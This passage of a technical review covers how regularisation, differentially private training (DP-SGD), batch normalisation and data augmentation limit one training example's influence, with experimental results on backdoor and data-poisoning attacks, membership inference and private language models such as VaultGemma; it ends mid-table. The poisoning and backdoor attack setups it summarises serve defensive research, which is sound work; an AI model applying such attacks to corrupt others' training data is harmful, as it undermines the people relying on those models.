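Neural networks rarely reach the exact minimum that these results assume. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) instead bounds how far one example can move a model in a given number of training steps. It compares two runs with the same starting parameters and the same random choices, on datasets of n examples that differ in only one. Each step uses one randomly chosen example, so it has a 1/n chance of using the one that differs. The runs stay identical until that happens, and that step then moves them apart by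 at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the largest possible gradient.

If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, steps on the shared examples never push the runs further apart. Adding up the expected movement over T steps gives

$$\text{largest expected change in loss} \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

So training for half as long at the same step size halves the limit. With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, ten passes through 50,000 examples give a limit of 0.2, and 90 passes give 1.8. The second limit is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The size of the dataset cancels out when the number of passes stays fixed, because a larger dataset also means more steps per pass. More data therefore lowers the limit only if training uses fewer passes or smaller steps.

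Hardt and colleagues prove that if a weight penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, a limit of 2L²/(γn) holds however long training lasts. This closely resembles Bousquet and Elisseeff's result.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even steps on shared examples can push the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues get around this by using the long stretch of training before the program first picks the differing example. If the step size at step t is at most c/t, the limit grows roughly as

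$$\frac{T^{\,q/(q+1)}}{n}$$

where q is c times a measure of how quickly the gradient can change. Weight penalties lower q. Dropout, which the proof treats as randomly zeroing part of each gradient, lowers the effective size of L. These results support the view that standard regularisation methods make training more stable, but they don't give usable guarantees for most real networks. Engineers often keep the step size constant for long periods, which breaks the c/t condition, and for very large q the limit grows almost in proportion to T.

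### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol tests an input-gradient penalty against backdoors, using the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\big] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input x, so it measures how fast the loss changes as the image changes. The penalty is closely related to adversarial training that imitates test-time attacks, which trains on the small input changes that raise the loss most. In a linear model, the penalty has the same effect as a stronger ridge penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance, it acts like a longer length scale, so the model treats more distant inputs as similar. This makes it harder for the model to give one answer for an ordinary image and another for the same image with a small trigger.

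Part of the case for preventing backdoors during training is that they can be hard to detect afterwards. One method looks for directions in which the loss curves sharply as the input changes. In Granziol's kernel model, the curvature that poisons create at a triggered input is

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

where Δf is the change in score that the poisons cause, r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisons, and ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, poisons that shift the score by 0.5 add a curvature of only 0.0025, which is easy to miss among the natural variation.

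Granziol found some evidence that real networks create this situation. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison rate, images with the trigger had internal features close to those of the target class. On average, they were 20% to 30% as far from that class as the same kinds of images without the trigger.

The main experiments used a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Poisoned images carried a small L-shaped mark and a false label, so that the model would learn to give that label to any image with the mark. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with a 2% poison rate and ordinary data augmentation (random crops and flips).

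| Penalty strength κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Poison success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Poison success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs (passes through the training data), raising the penalty from its weakest to its strongest setting lowered poison success by about 75 points and clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Most of the drop in poison success came in the second step, from 30,000 to 100,000. The table doesn't include an undefended model, but the accuracy loss relative to one is probably larger than 5.7 points, since Granziol reports that increasing the penalty always lowered test accuracy in the experiments without augmentation.

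These figures concern hundreds of poisons at a time. In CIFAR-10, 45,000 of the 50,000 training images lie outside the target class and could receive the mark, so a 2% rate means about 900 poisons in each epoch. The program chose which images to poison afresh each time it loaded them, so about 84% of the eligible images would have carried the mark at least once over 90 epochs, and nearly all of them over 450. This represents an attacker who controls the training pipeline, a stronger position than that of one who plants 900 fixed images in a dataset. Granziol also tested fixed poisons, without augmentation, and found broadly similar patterns with slightly weaker attacks.

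Longer training raised both accuracy and poison success at every penalty strength. The change was largest with the strongest penalty, where poison success rose from 6.63% to 70.68% and accuracy rose by 3.9 points. (Granziol's text gives the accuracy gain as about 2%, which doesn't match the table.) Stopping at 90 epochs was therefore a large part of the defence. However, the model was also trained on a wider variety of poisoned images in the longer runs, which may explain some of the increase.

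Granziol concludes that longer training, the gradient penalty and augmentation can together produce models that are highly accurate and robust. The table supports this only weakly. With a penalty of 30,000, the 450-epoch run was 1.4 points more accurate than the 90-epoch run with the weakest penalty, at almost the same poison success. But the 450-epoch run with the strongest penalty was nearly identical on both measures to the 90-epoch run with the middle penalty. Poison success was at least 70% for every 450-epoch model in the table.

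The paper also calls its defended networks immune to data poisoning. That is too strong, because poisoning with one kind of trigger still succeeded 6.63% of the time. The rate is low, though, since even without poisoning, a model with 75% accuracy would put roughly 3% of images into the target class by mistake if its errors were spread evenly. Granziol's other attack, which slightly warps the whole image, also became less effective as the penalty increased, but accuracy fell again.

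### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Granziol bases the claim that the trade-off between safety and accuracy is "unavoidable" on a theorem about the training data. The theorem states that a stronger gradient penalty increases a model's error on its training examples and lowers its effective degrees of freedom, which measure how flexibly it can fit the labels. Neither result implies lower accuracy on new inputs. For example, a model that stops fitting mislabelled training images has a higher training error but may well have a higher test accuracy.

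The proof is also incomplete on the training error. It treats the penalty as a longer length scale, which is supposed to make the model fit every pattern in the labels less closely. But a longer length scale improves the fit to smooth patterns and worsens it only for detailed ones. If every training label were the same, for example, it would reduce the training error.

Granziol did find that clean accuracy fell as this penalty increased, for the networks and penalty strengths tested. The paper's broader conclusion, that no defence can eliminate poisoning without making models less expressive, goes well beyond this result, because a defence that finds and deletes poisons need not limit what the model can learn from the remaining data. The long-tail argument is a better reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because it concerns accuracy on new inputs, but the size of that loss depends on the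 data.

### Choosing the penalty when some data may be poisoned

A developer may have to choose a penalty without knowing whether the data contains poisons. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) first illustrates the problem with a logistic regression classifier trained on 32 points in two dimensions. Adding one badly placed poison moved the decision boundary a long way when there was no penalty, but barely moved it when the penalty was strong. One point in 33 is a large share of the data, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to what one poison does in a large dataset.

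The main experiments used 5,000 training examples and from 0 to 1,750 poisons, in steps of 350. The tasks were to distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. The attacker wanted to raise the overall error rate and knew everything about the training method, including how the developer chose the penalty.

For logistic regression, a large fixed penalty limited the damage from the poisons but made the classifier less accurate when there were none, especially on aeroplanes and frogs. A penalty chosen by cross-validation on clean data kept accuracy good without an attack but gave little protection against one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose the penalty by testing the model on a small set of trusted examples, 500 for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. With no poisons, this was about as accurate as using no penalty. The chosen penalty rose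 with the number of poisons, up to a point, and with many poisons the method did about as well as the large fixed penalty.

Developers can therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss if they adjust the penalty to the data. Earlier tests kept the penalty fixed as the number of poisoned examples rose, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this made regularisation look weaker than it is. A larger trusted set did not always help, partly because the simulated attacker could also use it to design better poisoned examples.

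The method works only if the attack causes errors on the trusted examples. It probably wouldn't stop a backdoor, because trusted images don't contain the trigger and a backdoored model can classify them normally. In that case, tuning wouldn't favour a stronger penalty. The developer could choose a stronger one in advance, but that would reduce accuracy even if nobody had poisoned the data.

### Regularisation and membership inference

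Regularisation also makes membership inference harder. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) trained 20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that loss fell faster on training images than on other images. The gap widened with more epochs, so stopping earlier leaves the attacker a smaller gap to exploit.

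For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, they derive how the score on a training example relates to the score it would have got if the model had trained without it. When the numbers of examples and parameters are both very large, the score f on a training example behaves like

$$f(x_i) = \arg\min_{w}\;\Big[\gamma\,\ell(y_i,w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w-f_{-i}(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term pulls the score towards the example's own label, with a strength set by γ, and the second keeps it near the leave-one-out score. When the loss is half the squared error, this gives the earlier ridge calculation, with γ = 1/(nλ). A small γ makes training examples look much like new ones, which protects privacy and also means the model has learned little from each one.

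Tan and colleagues found that past a certain point, more regularisation improved privacy but lowered accuracy. At the same level of regularisation, larger models were more accurate but also more vulnerable to membership inference. In several experiments, though, a larger network with suitable early stopping was more accurate than a smaller one at the same level of privacy. So measuring the accuracy loss on one fixed model can overstate how much accuracy a developer must give up for privacy. A developer with enough computing power may be able to recover some of that accuracy by using a larger model and regularising it more.

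### Batch normalisation

Design choices made for unrelated reasons can also increase a model's dependence on unusual examples. Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. It speeds up training and often improves accuracy. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) compared networks with and without it, mostly on datasets where they had mislabelled 5% to 30% of the images (2,500 to 15,000 images on CIFAR-10).

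Networks with batch normalisation learned the wrong labels faster and more completely. Using data with 10% of the labels wrong, Doan and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual examples by training on subsets, much as Feldman and Zhang did. With batch normalisation, nearly all the mislabelled examples strongly influenced the network's predictions for those same examples. Without it, their influence varied much more.

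Membership inference also worked better against the normalised networks. The attack's average score for distinguishing training examples from others was at least 3% higher when 1% of the data was atypical, and at least 1% higher on ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The gap remained when Doan and colleagues compared networks with the same clean accuracy, so better classification alone doesn't explain it. The experiments did not use dropout or data augmentation, so the gap could be smaller in models that already have other forms of regularisation.

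Their explanation is that batch normalisation multiplies an unusual example's signal by γ/σ, where σ is the spread of values in the batch and γ is a scale that the network learns. Ordinary examples mostly determine σ, while examples that the network hasn't yet fitted push γ up. One training step then increases the network's confidence in the unusual example's label by roughly

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{1+t^2}{B}\right)^2$$

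times as much as it would without normalisation. Here B is the batch size, t is the example's distance from the batch average in units of σ, and the formula assumes that the example has little in common with the rest of the batch. For γ/σ = 2, a batch of 256 and an example five units from the average, the factor is about 3.2.

Removing batch normalisation lowered test accuracy modestly, and it reduced the fitting of wrong labels by more. Doan and colleagues also tried keeping batch normalisation and adding a penalty on γ/σ. With the penalty, LeNet, a small image classifier, learned almost none of the wrong labels instead of all of them, while its accuracy on correctly labelled examples stayed close to 100%. A stronger penalty reduced memorisation further but also began to harm generalisation.

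### When regularisation raises accuracy

Hardt and colleagues' analysis helps explain why regularisation can improve accuracy as well as stability. For convex losses, they show that

$$\text{expected test loss} \;\le\; \text{lowest training loss} + \text{optimisation error} + \text{stability limit}$$

where the lowest training loss is an average over possible datasets, and the optimisation error is how far training has stopped short of it. More training steps reduce the optimisation error but raise the stability limit. Early in training, the first effect is usually larger. Later the second can take over, and stopping at that point then improves accuracy while also limiting the effect of each example. Because this is an upper bound, it can't identify the best stopping point exactly, so engineers usually find it by testing on data they have held back.

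As Cheng and Barber's results suggest, regularisation helps more when labels are noisy. Return to the isolated example in kernel ridge regression, and suppose that its true value is 1 on average in square and that its label adds random noise. Without a penalty, the model copies the label, so its average squared error on the true value equals the noise variance σ². With a penalty, the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+(n\lambda)^2}{(1+n\lambda)^2}$$

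if the true value and the noise are independent and the noise averages zero. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, a noise variance of 10 gives an error of 0.91, compared with 10 without the penalty. But with a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty raises the error from 0.1 to 0.83. The best value of nλ here is simply σ², so a dataset with a few very noisy labels and many reliable ones has no single penalty that suits every example.

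Poisons can have the same effect as noisy labels. In Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments, regularisation made models trained on heavily poisoned data more accurate on ordinary test images, because the attack had been lowering that accuracy. Granziol's backdoors mostly left ordinary predictions alone, so suppressing them did not improve clean accuracy to a comparable degree.

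## Gradient clipping and noise: differentially private training

Regularisation limits the influence of a single example, but for most neural networks the limits are too loose to guarantee anything. Differentially private training provides a guarantee by limiting how far any one example can move the parameters at each training step, then adding random noise to hide the remaining effect. The standard algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced for neural networks.

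### One step of private training

DP-SGD repeats these operations, often thousands of times:

1. Draw a random batch, including each training example with the same small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
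5. Divide by the expected batch size B and move the parameters the opposite way.
6. Add the step to a running account of the total privacy loss.

With g for an example's gradient, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The guarantee needs both clipping and noise. If gradients were clipped but no noise was added, someone who saw the exact parameters could still detect a small contribution. Noise alone isn't enough either, because one example with a huge gradient could outweigh any fixed amount of it.

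Training adds noise to every parameter's gradient, so the total noise can easily be larger than the signal from the data. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) trained a digit classifier with 431,000 parameters, batches of 256 and a noise multiplier σ of 0.8. At each step, the noise vector is about 0.8 × √431,000 ≈ 525 times as long as the clipping limit, while the sum of the 256 clipped gradients is at most 256 times the limit. The classifier can still learn only because the noise partly cancels over many steps.

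Very large batches help a lot because their gradients can add up to far more than the noise. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise is about 19,400 times as long as the clipping limit, but less than 4% of the maximum length of the summed gradients. It can still hide any single sequence's contribution, which is at most one clipping limit.

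The accounting in the last step relies on random batches. Any given example is probably absent from a batch, which strengthens the guarantee. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give the formula: a step with privacy loss ε for the examples in its batch has a loss of only

$$\ln\big(1+q(e^{\epsilon}-1)\big)$$

for the dataset as a whole. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.017. A hundred epochs would take 10,000 such steps, and simply adding up their losses would give a useless total of about 170. The true total is much smaller, because it grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) explains.

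*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* compares two ways of calculating the total privacy loss, ε, for the same training run, with σ = 4 and q = 0.01. After 400 epochs, an older theorem gives ε = 24.22, while the paper's moments accountant gives 2.55. The difference comes entirely from the tighter proof. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report which accounting method they used, because a tighter calculation can be mistaken for a better training method.

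### What the guarantee means for one example

Suppose that some outcome of training, such as a model that rejects a particular loan application, has probability p when the training data doesn't include a certain person's record. If training is differentially private, adding the record can raise this probability to at most

$$e^{\epsilon}p+\delta$$

At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome's probability can rise from 1% to at most 2.7% (plus δ, which is normally tiny). At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, which puts the limit for the same outcome far above 100% and provides almost no constraint. Very rare outcomes are still restricted, since a one-in-a-million chance can't rise above 0.3%.

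The guarantee also applies in reverse, to removing the record and to the outcome not happening. If δ is negligible, combining these limits shows that one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}+1}$$

This limit is tighter than the e^ε − 1 that Black and Fredrikson used, and equals 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. The same calculation applies to membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1, but up to 99.97% sure at ε = 8.

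For k changed examples, applying the guarantee k times gives

$$e^{k\epsilon}p+\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Changing eight examples at ε = 1 therefore gives the same factor as changing one at ε = 8. The second term also grows quickly. At ε = 1, changing ten examples instead of one raises it from δ = 0.00001 to about 0.13.

One person can also account for several examples. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend for testing private training, has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If ε is 1 for each image, it is 4 for a patient with four images, and the factor e^ε is about 55.

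### A limit on what poisons can do

Privacy researchers designed this guarantee to prevent leaks, but it covers poisons as well, because a poison is just a changed training example. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out the consequences. They give the attacker a cost J, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, averaged over the training noise. If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, then changing k of the examples in dataset D can lower it to no less than

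$$J(\tilde D)\;\ge\; e^{-k\epsilon}J(D)$$

A matching result covers attackers who want to raise something, such as the poison success rate. To improve their result by a factor of τ, they need at least

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\tau$$

poisons. Raising the chance of a particular wrong prediction from 1% to 50%, for example, takes at least 40 poisons at ε = 0.1 and at least four at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the theorem doesn't rule out doing it with one.

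These numbers are minimums, and real attacks may need many more poisoned examples. Ma and colleagues attacked private logistic regression on 317 points in two dimensions, with ε = 0.1. Ten poisoned examples did not significantly reduce the attacker's cost, but the cost kept falling as the number rose from 20 to 100. With 100, the theorem would allow the cost to fall to about 1/22,000 of its original value, but the attacks reduced it far less. The theorem may be too pessimistic because it does not account for how the model learns, or the attacks may have been too weak.

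### Testing clipping and noise against poisons

A defence could work in practice even if its noise is too small for a useful guarantee. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested this by using DP-SGD without privacy accounting. They had found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean examples, which suggests that clipping affects the poisoned ones more.

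Hong and colleagues first tested a linear classifier that distinguishes dresses from coats, using 10,800 clean training images. The attacker added up to 4,320 images with randomly flipped labels, 40% as many as the clean ones. The paper reports the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the accuracy of the model trained on clean data. With all 4,320 added, the drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with clipping at C = 4. Since the classifier's accuracy was around 80%, clipping prevented a loss of a little over one percentage point. Adding noise made the drop larger than with clipping alone.

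The noise multipliers in this experiment were 0.1 or less. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues calculated that a multiplier of 0.1 corresponded to ε = 1,311 in a very different experiment with a language model. An ε that large gives no meaningful guarantee, and clipping without noise has no finite ε. Hong and colleagues did measure real protection, but without a meaningful guarantee, a cleverer attack might get around it.

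A stronger attack defeated clipping. With 40% poisons, the relative accuracy drop was 0.178 without a defence and 0.217 with clipping at C = 2, and looser clipping didn't help either. The attack used 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Clipping limits each copy's gradient separately, so thousands of identical gradients can still add up to a large update. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would probably catch them.

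#### One poison at a time

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that use a single poisoned example, which show more directly how much a model depends on one example. The attacker knew the model and made a barely visible change to one correctly labelled example, so that the model's internal features for it resembled those of a chosen target. For each of 100 targets, the attacker could try up to 100 such poisons, one at a time. The attack counted as a success if any of them caused the model to misclassify the target at any point during 50 epochs of retraining. The success rates are therefore higher than they would be with only one attempt.

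Without a defence, the attack succeeded for 46.58% of targets with logistic regression on shopping records (Purchase-100) and for 50% with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results with DP-SGD. Accuracy losses are fractions of the undefended model's accuracy, not percentage points.

| Data | Success, clipping only | Accuracy loss | Success, clipping and noise | Accuracy loss |
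|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 9.33% | below 0.1 | 8.97% | below 0.1 |
| Clothing pictures | 1.33% | 0.04 | 0% | below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.00% | 0.48 | 21.21% | 0.15 |

On the shopping records and the clothing pictures, clipping provided nearly all the protection. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone more than halved the success rate, but the network lost almost half its accuracy. The run with noise was just as well protected and lost much less accuracy. It may have used looser clipping, as the noise runs on the other two datasets did. If so, the noise made up for some of the protection lost by loosening the clipping.

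Clipping works much less well when the attacker can plant several poisons, because their clipped gradients can still add up, as with the copied coat images. On the shopping records, tightening the clipping limit from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons that a successful attack needed from 1.08 to 5.43, but the attacker still succeeded for over 94% of targets. Adding strong noise cut the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

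Private training from the start may not be practical for a developer. In another test on the shopping records, Hong and colleagues took a model that had been trained normally and used DP-SGD only for the retraining. This lowered the single-poison success rate from 46.58% to 17.81%. Using DP-SGD only for the original training, before any poison was present, lowered it to 16.67%. These percentages come from fewer than 80 targets each, so small differences between them mean little. The section on simulated poisons covers a later comparison by Geiping and others, which better shows how DP-SGD ranks against other defences.

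### The accuracy of private image classifiers

Training with a meaningful privacy guarantee and no additional data still greatly reduces accuracy. Rao and colleagues describe a large gap in accuracy between DP-SGD and ordinary training, even at moderate values of ε. Mokhtari and colleagues describe a method that did better than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 by first training the network on computer-generated random images, which need no privacy protection.

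Rao and colleagues' method reaches 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, well above DP-SGD. However, it protects only the images and treats the labels as public, so this figure isn't comparable with results for DP-SGD, which protects both. It is also less relevant to poisoning, since a false label often causes the damage.

Pre-training on public data makes a much bigger difference. A developer first trains a model normally on a large public collection, then uses DP-SGD to adapt it to the private data. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet this way, at ε = 0.5. That is a strong guarantee, with a factor of 1.65, but it covers only the private data. It doesn't limit the effect of poisoned examples in the public collection or protect people whose photographs are in it.

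High accuracy on standard datasets may also not carry over to sensitive data. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that public photographs often look much like the "private" ones in these tests, whereas medical images can look very different from anything in a public collection. Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different public data, so Mokhtari and colleagues propose four standard levels of pre-training, from none to unlimited, and fixed ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 8. They also suggest a baseline at ε = 0, a model trained only on public data, to show whether a private model has gained anything from the private examples.

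### Private language models

VaultGemma is the largest openly available language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, according to its developers. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, another Google model of similar size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Neither of those models was trained with differential privacy.

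| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The accuracy gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 ranges from 3 to 29 points and is largest on general knowledge, which depends most on individual facts. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods, so the accuracy loss from privacy is probably smaller.

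To test for memorisation, VaultGemma's developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It reproduced none of the passages, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. The formal guarantee, however, is weaker for repeated text, because a document could appear up to seven times in the training data and each copy counts as a separate example. For seven copies of one sequence, ε is 14 and the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million.

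Ramesh and colleagues measured how often private models make false claims. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mix of data but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it came out before any of those articles existed. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but the judges also found more false claims from the private version of another model than from its non-private version.

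The other model was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned on new Wikipedia articles. Its losses were smaller. The share of correct claims fell from 56.1% without privacy to 53.5% at ε = 8 for science topics, and from 37.7% to 31.6% for recent AI topics, which GPT-J's earlier training data could hardly have covered. The model scored 32.9% on those AI topics before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about them.

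Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times over the whole run. Yet ε = 13 is a very weak formal guarantee, since it allows a single example to multiply a probability by more than 400,000 in the worst case. Training with a weak guarantee can therefore still greatly reduce what a model learns. The facts made up only 580 examples per epoch, though, and a larger dataset would need less noise for the same ε, so 60 copies per epoch might be enough elsewhere.

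### Why private models need so much data

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how noise, model size and training time affect the loss. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used these runs to predict the results of other combinations, including batches much larger than any they had used. VaultGemma's developers later adapted the method and predicted their model's loss to within 1%.

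The noise in the average gradient is σ/B, so a larger batch size B reduces it. But a larger batch also includes each example more often, which uses up the privacy budget faster and eventually requires a larger σ. Increasing just one of batch size, amount of data and ε therefore helps less and less, and developers do best by increasing all three together.

For a given amount of computing, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. McKenna and colleagues estimate that with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. More computing also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, it brings little gain beyond 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters.

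They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10. VaultGemma reached that size at ε = 2 partly because its guarantee protects each sequence rather than each person. Its 13 trillion tokens of text make roughly 13 billion sequences.

Weakening the privacy guarantee recovers the lost accuracy only slowly. Ordinary language models train best on about 20 tokens per parameter, while private ones with ε between 1 and 10 typically need 1,000 to 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for ordinary training. A developer who chooses a very large ε can therefore lose accuracy without getting a meaningful guarantee.

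### Small groups lose the most

Average accuracy can hide large losses for particular groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 examples of each of the other digits, and trained a classifier in four ways. The private version had ε of about 6.2.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
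| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% |

Accuracy on 2s fell only from 99% to 98% with both. Because 8s make up about a tenth of the test set, the 20-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by just two points.

The model takes longer to learn a rare class, so examples from that class have larger gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most. A batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s, so the noise can drown out what remains of their gradients. Without the noise, even small gradients would still affect the model, and without clipping, the gradients would be large enough to be distinguishable from the noise. Hong and colleagues found that poisons also have unusually large gradients, which is why the defence hurts both them and rare groups. The long-tail argument predicts this pattern, but here it affects a class with 500 examples, not just isolated ones.

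Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns with real groups. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. A classifier that labeled tweets as positive or negative lost more accuracy on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 training tweets. In an age classifier, the groups that already had the lowest accuracy tended to lose the most. Factors other than group size also matter. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of animal photographs, but the private model still classified them well.

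Longer training did not close the gap on the 8s. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε. A common remedy for rare classes is to repeat their examples, but in private training this weakens the privacy guarantee for each repeated example. If an example appears 12 times, its guarantee goes from ε to 12ε.

Researchers have since tried to change the training algorithm itself. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) set out to prevent unequal losses between groups. Esipova and colleagues later developed a variant called DPSGD-Global-Adapt. As *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes, they measure the loss for each group k as

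$$\pi_k=\text{acc}(\omega^*;D_k)-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{acc}(\tilde\omega;D_k)\big]$$

where ω* is the ordinary model, ω̃ is the private one and D_k is the group's data. The aim is to make this loss similar for all groups. Equal losses are not necessarily small, because a method could also equalise them by making the majority's accuracy worse. The problem remains open: *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists amplified bias among the weaknesses of DP-SGD, along with its sensitivity to the clipping limit, the noise level, the learning rate and the batch size.

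## Noise, mixing and voting applied to the training data

DP-SGD limits each example's effect by changing every training step. Developers can instead change the training data. Adding noise to images or blending them together takes little compute and often lowers accuracy by only a few points, but in practice it gives no useful guarantee. Splitting the data among many models that vote does give guarantees, called certificates, but usually lowers accuracy much more.

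### Mixing images together

Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. If the images are x₁ and x₂ and their labels y₁ and y₂, the blend is

$$\hat x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. Cutout blanks out a random patch, and MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

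Engineers developed these methods to improve accuracy, but the methods may also weaken poisons, because the model rarely trains on a poisoned image whole and at full strength. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. In their first experiment, they added a 4 × 4-pixel patch to either 500 (a tenth) or all 5,000 of the training images in one class, the target class. The attack succeeds when the trained model classifies a patched image from another class as the target class.

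| Training | Clean accuracy, 500 poisons | Poison success, 500 poisons | Clean accuracy, 5,000 poisons | Poison success, 5,000 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 94% | 57% | 85% | 100% |
| Mixup | 95% | 42% | 85% | 100% |
| CutMix | 95% | 23% | 94% | 36% |

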